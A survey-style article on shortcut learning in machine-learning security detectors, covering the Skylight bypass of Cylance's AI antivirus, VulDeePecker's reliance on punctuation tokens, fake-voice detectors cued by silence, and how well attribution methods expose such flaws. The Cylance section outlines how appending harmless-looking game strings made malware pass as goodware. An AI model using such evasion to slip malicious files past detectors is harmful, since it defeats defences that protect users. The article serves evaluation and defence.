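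Cylance's antivirus scores files from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the WannaCry ransomware's score rose from −1,000 to 545 in Skylight's test. Skylight also ran malicious files on a machine with the antivirus installed, and it did not stop them.

Reports vary on how often the bypass worked. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware* gives Skylight's success rate as 100% for the ten most prominent malicious programs of May 2019 and almost 90% for a larger set of 384. For the same 384 files, Vice gives about 84%, and SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus* gives over 83%. CERT Coordination Center's vulnerability notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation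 Bypass* (2019), gives approximately 85%, which is a reported figure and not the result of a separate test. The notice also gives Cylance's figure of 50% from internal testing, without identifying the files used.

These figures describe files that somebody had altered to exploit the bias, so they don't measure the share of ordinary malware that the product missed. CERT considered the difference between 85% and 50% unimportant in practice, because an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

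Skylight and Cylance explained the bias differently. Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, told Vice that Cylance had deliberately made an allowance for certain known programs because its model was raising false alarms on them, but had given this allowance too much weight. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, described something closer to a learned bias. He said that a model learns the attributes of good files during training, and that it was "entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that".

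Both accounts may be partly right. CERT describes a combination of models with some unusual design choices meant to let known software through, but also calls the result a common weakness of machine learning. In their packing study, Aghakhani and colleagues discuss the case and point out that games often use packing and disguise their code to prevent cheating, so they resemble malware. A vendor then has to choose between false alarms on games and a bias in their favour. On either account, the detector was meant to recognise a harmless game but instead treated files that shared some of the game's text as safe.

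### The vendor's reply and the fix

Cylance at first suggested that Skylight might have misconfigured the product. Three days after the disclosure, BlackBerry (2019) confirmed the problem but denied that it was a universal bypass, saying the technique worked against one anti-malware component "in certain circumstances". The company added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It also listed the product's other defences, such as memory protection and script control, but gave no figures for how often these would have stopped the altered files.

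CERT expected the fix to work against the strings Skylight had used and to make similar ones harder to find. It doubted that the fix removed the underlying weakness, because attackers could almost certainly still manipulate the model through its remaining features. Ashkenazy doubted that Cylance could easily retrain the model, since the bias towards games was meant to prevent false alarms.

BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, a British testing company, to examine the new version. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the product detected every altered file, including some that SE Labs had changed in other ways. The vendor's summary omits the number of files tested. It also omits the false-positive rate, so readers cannot tell whether Cylance's fix for the bias caused more false alarms on games.

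Skylight published its findings without warning Cylance first, which Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called completely irresponsible. Skylight responded to such complaints by saying that it had withheld the details an attacker would need and had since given them to Cylance.

### Why earlier product tests had not found the bias

Cylance had done well in independent tests. In SE Labs' *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018), which Cylance sponsored, the testers took a model from May 2015, cut it off from updates and the internet, and exposed it to 45 threats that appeared 11 to 33 months later. The model stopped 43 of them and produced no false positives on 50 popular applications and 50 popular websites.

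The test was demanding in one respect: every threat was newer than the model, and the Android studies showed that many academic detectors do badly on newer threats. But SE Labs used the threats as found in circulation, and ordinary malware is unlikely to contain text from a particular game. A model with the bias would therefore have received the same score as an otherwise identical model without it, which is a case of underspecification. Checking popular applications for false alarms would not have exposed the bias either, because favouring popular software reduces those false alarms.

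AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Endpoint Protection Test* (2018) had similar limits. Cylance stopped 99.5% of 1,000 new malicious files. In a separate test with malicious websites and emails, it stopped 99.7% of the threats but raised 12 false alarms on 300 harmless cases. Bitdefender, a competitor of Cylance, commissioned the work, so a wish to please Cylance cannot explain the good results.

Another part of the same test shows why testers need harmless cases. AV-Comparatives tried 25 attacks that mostly used scripts or flaws in other software, and Cylance blocked 24. But its default settings blocked all scripts, including 25 harmless ones from Microsoft that the testers ran. AV-Comparatives left the score of 24 out of its results table because the product was not distinguishing harmless scripts from malicious ones.

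NSS Labs included several evasion techniques in a 2017 test of CylancePROTECT, but a standard set of techniques may miss a weakness specific to one product's model. Skylight found the weakness in CylancePROTECT by reverse-engineering the software and studying how it calculated its scores.

Some testers had trouble getting Cylance's product. AV-Comparatives (2016) reported that it and another laboratory, MRG Effitas, tried to buy a licence through two IT firms and found this "nearly impossible", until a third party gave them access. Customers who ran their own tests sometimes depended on the vendor for malware samples. SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry* describes a customer's test in which Cylance flagged all 48 samples it had supplied, while competing products flagged fewer. Nine of the 48 were harmless, so Cylance's perfect score included nine false alarms.

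Developers can test for this kind of bias directly by adding harmless material to a malicious program. The program is still malicious, so they know the correct verdict in advance, which is unusual for an intervention test in security. CERT advised developers to test their models against published tools that generate misleading inputs, and to keep using signatures and hand-written rules alongside machine learning.

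Product testing has since moved further towards complete attacks. In SE Labs' *Advanced Security Test Report* (2025), the testers behaved like real intruders, probing a target, gaining access, and then trying to steal information, damage systems or reach other machines on the network. This measures whether the whole product stops an intruder, which is mainly what a customer wants to know. It gives less information about the static model, because the product still gets credit for stopping an attack if another component catches a file that the model wrongly passed.

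## Vulnerability detectors that relied on punctuation and placeholder tokens

A vulnerability detector searches ordinary software for mistakes that an attacker could exploit. One common mistake is the buffer overflow, in which a program copies more data into a reserved block of memory, called a buffer, than the buffer can hold. The excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which may let an attacker crash the program or take control of it. Whether a copy overflows depends on the size of the buffer and the amount of data.

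*VulDeePecker* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2018) presented a neural network of the same name that looks for vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. On the paper's test data, the network did far better than tools with hand-written rules. Two later studies, whose teams shared several members, rebuilt the network and found that its predictions seemed to depend heavily on brackets, commas and placeholder tokens.

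### How VulDeePecker reads a program

VulDeePecker starts from calls to library functions, because many vulnerabilities come from using these functions wrongly. It handles each call as follows:

1. It collects the lines of code that affect the values passed to the library function. If the function takes in outside data, such as network traffic, it collects the lines that this data affects. The lines may come from several parts of the program. Li and colleagues call the result a code gadget.
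2. It replaces the names that the programmer chose with generic ones, such as VAR0 for a variable and FUN0 for a function.
3. It splits the gadget into tokens, the smallest units of code, such as a name, a bracket or a plus sign. It cuts longer gadgets to 50 tokens and pads shorter ones.
4. It turns each token into a list of numbers. A recurrent neural network reads the sequence in both directions and labels the gadget as vulnerable or not.

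The 61,638 gadgets came from two collections run by NIST, the US standards institute. One lists flaws in real software, and the other also includes test programs written to contain a flaw. On buffer errors, VulDeePecker had a recall of 93.0% and a false-positive rate of 5.7%, compared with 58.9% and 43.1% for Checkmarx, a commercial tool with hand-written rules.

The detector's false-positive rate was 22.9% on the 266 test gadgets from real products, compared with 3.4% on the rest. Li and colleagues suspect that the network had seen too few real examples in training, and they consider the combined figure more practical. However, the 22.9% figure is more relevant to a company that scans its own code, because all of that code is real software.

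They also ran VulDeePecker on three other products and found four vulnerabilities that the vendors had quietly fixed in later versions. The other tools found only one of the four. Li and colleagues do not say how many false alarms the search produced.

### Facts that the preprocessing removes

Arp and colleagues show a code snippet from the dataset before and after preprocessing. The code creates two buffers and copies the contents of one into the other.

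| Original code | What the network receives |
|---|---|
| `data = new char[10+1];` | `VAR0 = new char [ INT0 + INT1 ] ;` |
| `char source[10+1] = SRC_STRING;` | `char VAR1 [ INT0 + INT1 ] = VAR2 ;` |
| `memmove(data, source, (strlen(source) + 1) * sizeof(char));` | `memmove ( VAR0 , VAR1 , ( strlen ( VAR1 ) + INT1 ) * sizeof ( char ) ) ;` |

The placeholders still show that the two buffers are the same size, but if the sizes differed, they would not show which buffer was larger. Suppose the text to be copied has ten characters, plus one that marks its end. The copy overflows if the programmer changes the first line to `new char[5+1]`, but is safe with `new char[20+1]`. If the placeholders are numbered in order of appearance, both versions produce the same tokens. A detector that receives only these tokens must give both versions the same label, so it will get one wrong.

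This loss may not have affected the original network, since Li and colleagues describe replacing only variable and function names. The number placeholders appear in the two rebuilt versions, although Arp and colleagues attribute them to the original method.

The limit of 50 tokens comes from the original paper. The snippet above fits, with 41 tokens, but the dataset's 6,166,401 tokens average about 100 per gadget, so the cut discards at least half of them. For a call like `memmove`, VulDeePecker cuts from the beginning of the gadget, where the program often sets the size of the buffer. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a program copies 100 characters into a buffer for 50. The cut leaves only the placeholder for the size and the closing punctuation from the line that creates this buffer, so the network's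 input no longer shows which buffer the size belongs to.

### Passing relevance backwards through a network

Both studies used attribution methods to see which tokens the network responded to. Arp and colleagues chose layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It takes the network's output score and passes it backwards, one layer at a time, until every input token has a share. The shares, known as relevance, must add up to the same total in every layer:

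$$\sum_i r_i^{l} = \sum_j r_j^{l+1} \qquad \text{for every } l < L$$

Here $r_i^{l}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and $L$ is the number of layers. In its simplest form, LRP divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each input added to the neuron's value.

Suppose a network gives a snippet a score of 10 for "vulnerable", and LRP has already assigned 8 of those points to neuron A and 2 to neuron B. Three tokens feed into both neurons.

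| Token | Added to A's value | Relevance from A | Added to B's value | Relevance from B | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[` | 3 | 6 | −1 | −1 | 5 |
| `INT1` | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| `memmove` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The bracket supplied 3 of the 4 units in A's value, so it receives 6, which is three quarters of A's relevance. It lowered B's value by 1, so it receives −1 from B, and its total is 5. The three totals add up to the original score of 10. In practice, LRP adds a small constant to the divisor, because contributions that nearly cancel out would otherwise produce very large values. The totals then add up only approximately to the original score.

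Attribution methods often disagree. Warnecke and colleagues compared six of them on VulDeePecker, and each picked a different set of ten most important tokens. In the example with 100 characters, Integrated Gradients highlighted the call that fills the source buffer, while LIME highlighted the copy and treated the filling call as evidence against a vulnerability.

Warnecke and colleagues tested the accuracy of each explanation method by deleting the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how quickly the network's confidence in its prediction fell. On this test, where lower scores are better, LIME scored 0.571, Integrated Gradients 0.574, LRP 0.625 and SHAP, the worst method, 0.869. But LIME relies on random variations of the input, and on average fewer than half of its top ten tokens stayed the same from one run to the next. LRP gives the same result every time, so it is a reasonable choice,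 though it was not the most accurate method here.

### What the explanations highlighted

Arp and colleagues applied LRP to every snippet in the training set and noted the ten most important tokens in each. The table lists the tokens that appeared most often in these top tens.

| Token | Share of snippets | Token | Share of snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| `INT1` | 70.8% | `char` | 38.8% |
| `(` | 61.1% | `]` | 32.1% |
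| `*` | 47.2% | `+` | 31.1% |
| `INT2` | 45.7% | `VAR0` | 28.7% |
| `INT0` | 38.8% | `,` | 26.0% |

Brackets and commas are common in both vulnerable and harmless code, and the number placeholders often stand for buffer sizes. Arp and colleagues conclude that the network relied on combinations of artefacts in the dataset. Warnecke and colleagues had also found many semicolons, brackets and equals signs among the highlighted tokens, but wrote more cautiously that this "seems to indicate" overfitting.

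The table is weaker evidence than it looks because it does not account for how common each token is. If a token occurs four times in a 50-token snippet, ten tokens picked at random will include it about 60% of the time. The opening bracket's 61.1% could therefore arise even if the network relied on it no more than on other tokens.

Arp and colleagues also found that some buffer sizes occurred almost only in harmless code. Of 116 buffers of size 32, for example, 115 were in harmless snippets, as were 96 of 100 buffers of size 1,024. This flaw in the dataset cannot explain much about the rebuilt network, which received a placeholder instead of the number. These sizes are also rare compared with the 6,364 buffers of size 100, which appeared in harmless code about as often as expected from the dataset's make-up.

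### A linear model on three-token sequences

A simple baseline provided stronger evidence about the dataset, as one had for the intrusion detector Kitsune. Arp and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine, which adds up a weight for each three-token sequence in a snippet. The model does not use the position of each sequence, so it cannot follow a buffer from the line that creates it to the line that fills it.

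| Model | Parameters | Area under the ROC curve | Recall at a 2.9% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 1,200,000 | 0.984 | 0.818 |
| Linear model | 66,000 | 0.986 | 0.963 |
| Automatically chosen mix of standard models | 850,000 | 0.982 | 0.894 |

The linear model is 18 times smaller and missed 3.7% of the vulnerable snippets, while the rebuilt VulDeePecker network missed 18.2%. The rebuilt network performed about as well as the original, for which Li and colleagues had reported a miss rate of 18.0% on this type of flaw at the same false-positive rate.

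A detector can evidently score well on this dataset without working out how the lines of a snippet relate to one another. Arp and colleagues infer that VulDeePecker probably ignores these relations too and merely combines special tokens. The explanations make this plausible, but the baseline does not prove it, because a network can use a more complicated rule than the data requires. To settle the question, a tester would have to change the relation between a buffer and its contents without changing the short token sequences, then check whether the verdict changed.

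### Identifying programmers by code they did not use

Arp and colleagues ran this kind of intervention test on a related task, identifying a program's author from coding style. Their data came from Google Code Jam 2017, a contest in which 204 programmers had each solved the same eight problems, so a model could not identify a programmer by the topic of the code.

The contest rewarded speed, however, so many programmers pasted a personal template of ready-made functions, needed or not, into every solution. Arp and colleagues wrote a tool that removes unused code and tested two published methods. When they removed unused code from the test files only, accuracy fell by 48% for both methods. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained the models, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original level.

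The trained models therefore depended on the templates, but the programs also contained other clues to their authors that the models could learn. A template is a fair clue for identifying contestants in the same contest, but it gives an investigator little help in finding out who wrote a piece of malware.

### Rewritten code and paired fixes

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, proposed testing vulnerability detectors with rewrites that do not change what a program does, such as removing unused code, renaming a variable or adding a statement that never runs. The correct verdict stays the same after such a rewrite, so if the detector's verdict changes, it has responded to something irrelevant.

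Builders can try to fix this by adding rewritten code to the training data, but a detector may then learn to ignore only those rewrites. Risse and Böhme therefore apply one kind of rewrite to the training data and a different kind to the test data.

They also proposed a test in which the correct answer does change. The tester gives the detector a vulnerable function and the same function after its developers fixed it. The two versions are usually very similar, so a detector that responds to style, length or subject matter will give both the same label and get exactly half of the answers right.

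Each test can expose flaws that the other misses. A detector that labels everything harmless passes every rewrite test, because its verdict never changes, but it fails on every vulnerable function in the pairs. A detector that has learned to recognise typical features of a fix, such as an added check, may do well on the pairs but still change its verdict when somebody adds an irrelevant check.

The best models in these experiments reached up to 70% accuracy on the usual tests but could not distinguish vulnerable functions from their fixed versions. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) later described that result as barely better than a coin flip.

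Language models fine-tuned on vulnerable code raise the same question. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) uses the term "semantic trap" for when a model learns what vulnerable code tends to be used for instead of what makes it vulnerable. For example, a model might flag any function that parses images because many known flaws were in such functions. One sign of the trap is that the model's predictions get worse after rewrites that don't change the code's security logic.

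### Whether one function contains enough information

Most of this research assumes that a detector can judge whether a function is vulnerable without seeing the surrounding code. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection from 2020 to 2024 and found that 88% defined the task this way. To check the assumption, two of them spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions labelled as vulnerable in three popular datasets.

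Only 151 of the functions were the source of a vulnerability. The datasets' makers had labelled a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it, but a fix often also changes functions that are not faulty. For instance, if a developer adds a parameter to a faulty function, every function that calls it needs a small change.

Recognising the vulnerability in any of the 151 truly vulnerable functions required information from elsewhere in the program. One function divides by `num_splits` and crashes if that value is zero, but whether it can be zero depends on the code that calls the function. Most of the other vulnerabilities also depended on the values passed to the function or on what another function did.

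Risse and colleagues conclude that detecting vulnerabilities from a single function's code is an ill-defined task. That is true if a detector has to be certain, but most detectors only have to estimate a probability. A function that divides by an unchecked value is more likely to be vulnerable than one that checks it first, so a function's code alone can be fair evidence. Their result also depends partly on their labelling rule, which counted only the function as vulnerable when developers could have fixed a flaw either there or in the code that called it.

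In their other experiment, which is harder to explain away, they trained a simple model on word counts alone, without word order, and reported results comparable to those of the best published detectors. Legitimate evidence of an unchecked division is hard to find in word counts, because they don't show whether a check comes before the division or applies to the same value.

VulDeePecker partly avoids the problem because a code gadget can include lines from several functions, but the 50-token limit removes much of this context.

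### Language models and 23 simple counts

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset meant to correct many of these faults, and a stricter measure, the share of vulnerable functions a detector misses when it may flag at most 0.5% of the harmless ones. PrimeVul combines earlier datasets, with duplicates and unsuitable fixes removed, and its test code is more recent than its training code. Of its 224,533 functions, 6,062 (2.7%) are vulnerable. It includes pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, which share at least 80% of their code, according to *Learning to Focus* (2025).

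*LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) used PrimeVul to compare language models with a mix of standard classifiers trained on 23 simple measurements of a function, such as the number of loops, local variables and memory operations. Training the classifiers took ten minutes.

| Detector | F1 on PrimeVul, in per cent |
|---|---|
| UniXcoder, a fine-tuned code model | 20.7 |
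| 23 simple measurements | 20.3 |
| StarCoder 2, a much larger fine-tuned model | 17.1 |
| GPT-4o with written instructions | 5.3 |
| Random guessing | 4.4 |

The number of local variables alone achieved more than 90% of the score achieved with all 23 measurements. Longer functions have more places for a mistake, and they tend to have more local variables. Length is therefore a fair reason to check a function first, but it is nearly useless for telling a vulnerable function from its fixed version.

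Weissberg and colleagues then tested whether the models depended on such measurements. Using earlier and later versions of each function from the project's history, they compared the change in the measurements with the change in the model's prediction. The measurements explained 42% of the variation for UniXcoder, and 38% and 25% for PDBERT and LineVul, two other models of similar size. They explained almost none for StarCoder 2 and CodeGen 2.5, the two largest fine-tuned models.

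Weissberg and colleagues suspect that the larger models use other simple features, because deeper analysis should have produced better scores, but they did not test this. Their intervention is also less controlled than a rewrite. They used real edits to keep the code natural, and acknowledge that such edits change several measurements at once. An edit may also add or remove the flaw itself, in which case the prediction should change.

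The GPT-4o result needs the most caution. The team did not fine-tune the model, and tested it on a sample of 2,000 functions, of which only about 50 would have been vulnerable. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and it had to judge each function without seeing the rest of the program.

### Models that can read the whole program

Developers now also build agents, language models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as code search or a compiler. *Antares* (2026), for example, concerns models for agents that locate vulnerabilities. Low scores on isolated functions are weak evidence about how well such agents perform, because an agent can look up information the function lacks. In the case of `num_splits`, it can search for every place that calls the function, check whether any of them could pass a zero, and run the program with an input that causes this.

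If the program crashes, the crash is evidence of a flaw, whatever made the agent suspect that function. If the builders require such evidence before the agent reports anything, a shortcut causes fewer false alarms. But a crash doesn't show how serious the flaw is, and some vulnerabilities, such as a missing password check, don't cause crashes.

Tools do less to prevent missed flaws. An agent that chooses where to look by function length or suspicious names may never open the file that contains the flaw, and its report would not reveal the omission. Since the pretraining data may include known flaws and their fixes, testers should use flaws discovered after the model's training ended. They can also apply Risse and Böhme's two tests to the whole program. The agent should still report the flaw after testers rename the program's functions and variables, and it should not report the flaw in the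 fixed version.

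## Experiments with known shortcuts: how often explanations find them

Developers who apply an attribution method or a surrogate model to a detector usually have no correct answer to check the explanation against. Researchers can test explanations properly when they already know which shortcut a model uses. They train a model on data with a well-documented flaw, or one they planted themselves, and see whether the explanations reveal the flaw. Most planted shortcuts are in photographs and X-rays, so the results apply only loosely to detectors that analyse network traffic or code.

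### Silence in recordings of fake voices

A fake-voice detector judges whether a recording is of a real person or was produced by a speech synthesis or voice conversion program. ASVspoof 2019 is the most established dataset for this task. While training detectors on it, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, 2021) noticed that the genuine recordings tend to have longer silences at the beginning and end than the fake ones. This is probably because developers of speech synthesisers trim silence from their training data, so the synthesisers produce little of it.

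To test how well silence alone distinguishes fake from genuine recordings, the team trained a small network on only the length of the silence before the speech starts. Its equal error rate on the test data was 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags among genuine recordings. The team then trained three larger networks on the audio itself, with and without the silence at both ends.

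| Network | Equal error rate, original audio | Equal error rate, trimmed audio |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| CNN | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 27.3% |

Without the silence, all three did worse than the network given only the length of the silence. In a separate run, the team trained an LSTM on the original audio and trimmed only the test recordings. Its error rose from 7.4% to 35.3%.

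However, trimming the silence also removes the faint background noise and traces of the microphone it contains. Müller and colleagues point out that a synthesiser may not imitate these perfectly, so a detector can legitimately use them. The trimming results therefore show that the networks needed the silent passages, but not how much of this was due to the passages' length.

Later studies found the same dependence in newer models. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, trained a small classifier on each of the twelve layers of WavLM, a frozen, pretrained speech model. When they trimmed silence from the test audio but not the training audio, the equal error rate rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. Retraining on speech without silence did not fully solve the problem in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023), where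 the retrained detectors still had difficulty with unfamiliar kinds of fake.

### A shortcut or a change in recording conditions

A detector's score can also fall because the test recordings went through a telephone line, even if the detector has learned no shortcut. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, try to tell the two causes apart. They divide the properties of a recording into traces that synthesis always leaves ($Z$), habits of a particular production process, such as trimming silence ($C_d$), and conditions unrelated to whether the voice is fake, such as a telephone codec ($C_i$). Let $S$ be the true label and $\hat{Z}$ the model's internal representation of the recording. A shortcut requires two conditions:

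$$C_d \not\perp S \ \text{ in the training data} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{Z} \not\perp C_d \mid Z$$

In the training data, the production habit is correlated with the label, and the model's representation contains information about that habit that the real traces of synthesis don't provide. If only $C_i$ changes between training and testing, the score drops because of domain shift, which can affect even a model that has learned the right features.

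Rubio and colleagues checked the first condition by comparing genuine and fake recordings directly. For the second, they altered the test recordings in several ways:

- They added four seconds of digital silence or white noise at the beginning or end.
- They removed a band of frequencies or lowered the sampling rate.
- They added noise to the whole recording or changed its volume.

Adding silence is the most informative of these changes because it leaves the speech intact. Removing the frequencies below 2 kHz from all recordings worsened every model's performance, but Rubio and colleagues attribute this to the loss of real evidence, not to a shortcut.

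They trained the same kind of model in two ways, one adding artificial distortions to the training audio and the other using a wider set of changes that included trimming silence. The table shows the results after they added four seconds of silence to the start of the fakes. The cost combines both kinds of error, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Training | Cost on original audio | Relative increase | Cost after the change |
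|---|---|---|---|
| Distortions only | 0.004 | 63.7 | about 0.26 |
| Wider set, including trimming | 0.203 | 0.49 | about 0.30 |

The first model clearly depends on silence. Rubio and colleagues describe models trained the second way as "fully decoupled" from the shortcut, but the second model started out so much worse that both ended up at a similar cost. When the team also added silence to the genuine recordings, the costs were about 0.26 and 0.18. The two training methods also differ in their use of echo, background noise and codecs, so trimming may not be the only reason for the second model's stability.

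For contrast, the team looked at recordings that had passed through telephone codecs. The GSM codec raised the two models' cost by similar proportions, 0.81 and 0.68, and Rubio and colleagues take this similarity as the mark of domain shift. This is plausible, but models trained on the same data can also share a shortcut, which would make their performance decline together.

### Shortcuts that the examiner does not suspect

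None of the fake-voice experiments needed an attribution method. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested such methods by planting shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, added to the training images of one class.

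They first tested whether each model had learned the shortcut. They added the mark to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the marked class. They treated the model as dependent on the mark if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched whichever mark was added. This intervention test provided the known answer for the experiment.

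The attribution methods produce a map highlighting the important areas of the image. Adebayo and colleagues measured each map's visual similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with a score of 1 meaning identical.

| Method | Hand X-rays, model uses the tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores the tag | Dogs, model uses the tag | Dogs, model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
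| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but often also when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, this measure barely distinguished the two kinds of model.

An examiner who does not know about the tag may look only at images without one. On untagged hand X-rays, three of the four methods gave noticeably different maps for the two kinds of model (similarities of 0.35 to 0.39). But an examiner would not normally have a clean model for comparison, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

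Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median rating for a model with a shortcut was 4. With any of three types of explanation it was 3, so the explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. When the researchers warned participants about possible shortcuts, only the group given TCAV explanations rejected the model, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a model depends on concepts that the user chooses in advance, so it cannot reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to include.

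*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unsuspected shortcuts and proposes a common measure for comparing explanation methods.

Another planted-shortcut experiment produced mixed results. Müller, Burgert and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts*, simulated four camera faults and linked each to the image's class. They wanted to show that website owners could add such faults to their pictures to make them useless for training. The table shows the results for chest X-rays with three classes. The lower rows give the difference between each model's explanations and those of a clean model. The first column is a control, a second clean model trained in the same way.

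| | No shortcut | Dust | Colour shift | Lens effect | Sensor pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 93.7% | 35.8% | 34.1% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.5 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Saliency map | 9.7 | 11.7 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 24.8 | 24.4 | 24.9 | 25.0 | 40.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

Each fault reduced the model to roughly the level of guessing, but only the sensor pattern clearly changed the explanations, and even that barely changed the saliency maps. The paper's abstract describes such shortcuts as difficult to detect with explanation methods, while its conclusion states that the methods can indicate them. The figures mostly support the abstract, but they measure the total change in the explanation map. A few highlighted specks of dust could add little to that total and still be obvious to a person.

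### Highlighted watermarks that did not matter

In a much-cited 2019 example, an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the researchers concluded that the model was using the watermark to recognise horses. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether that kind of conclusion is safe. They trained models to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs:

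- 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark.
- Half of each had one.
- None had one.

Only the first version contained a shortcut, and models trained on that version learned it. Their area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

Clark and colleagues then measured how strongly five attribution methods highlighted the watermarked area. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation, while whether the watermark had been paired with one animal in training explained at most 3%. The methods highlighted the watermark even for models trained on images without watermarks, much as a simple edge-detection filter would. The horse model may well have used the watermark, but the highlighting alone is poor evidence that it did.

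The result may be less of a problem for security detectors, because a byte or a permission does not stand out visually as a watermark does. Clark and colleagues also discarded the sign of each score, which shows whether a feature counted for or against a class. But other experiments found similar problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that several types of method give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. In *Hide and Seek* (2026), researchers planted shortcuts at four rates and expected a sound method to give real features less importance as the models relied on them less. The scores of one concept-based method moved strongly in the opposite direction on photographs of faces (a correlation of −0.84).

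### Explanation methods on security models

Warnecke and colleagues, whose results for VulDeePecker showed how much explanations can disagree, also tested the same six methods on two Android malware detectors and a detector of malicious PDF files. They used six criteria:

1. Accuracy: the detector's confidence should fall quickly when the tester removes the features that the method ranks highest.
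2. Sparsity: the method should mark only a few features as important, so that an analyst can check them.
3. Completeness: the method should give a usable explanation for every possible input.
4. Stability: repeated runs on the same input should highlight the same features.
5. Efficiency: the method should not hold up the analyst's work.
6. Robustness: an attacker should not be able to change the explanation independently of the verdict.

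The table gives averages over the four detectors. Lower is better for accuracy, and higher is better for sparsity and stability.

| Method | Accuracy | Sparsity | Stability | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 s |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 s |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 s |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.2 s |
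| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 s |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 s |

Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP for testers who can access the network's internal values, and LIME for those who can't. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA randomly remove features and check how the detector's verdict changes. This often fails for harmless apps, because removing features rarely makes them look malicious. The problem affected more than 65% of the apps in one Android dataset. None of the six methods met the robustness criterion.

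The models in this comparison had no planted shortcut, so the ranking does not show which method is best at finding one. The explanations did reveal suspicious features, such as the PDF detector's use of the number of US letter-sized boxes in a document. They also revealed sound ones, including the code that intercepts text messages and calls in one family of Android malware.

Newer studies confirm parts of the ranking and contradict others. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026), which promotes its own method, also found LIME, SHAP and LEMNA less stable than other methods. But in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), SHAP had the highest average faithfulness for neural networks on four intrusion datasets, whereas Warnecke and colleagues had found it the least accurate. The order of the other methods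 depended on how the researchers varied the inputs, and LIME's faithfulness score changed sign in five of twelve comparisons.

*Extending XReason* (2025) compared SHAP and LIME with explanations derived by formal proof, for a detector trained on CIC-IDS-2017 data. Their average rank correlations with the formal explanations were only 0.14 and 0.18. A close match was unlikely because the formal method gives features only two ranks, inside or outside the explanation.

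### What an explanation can establish

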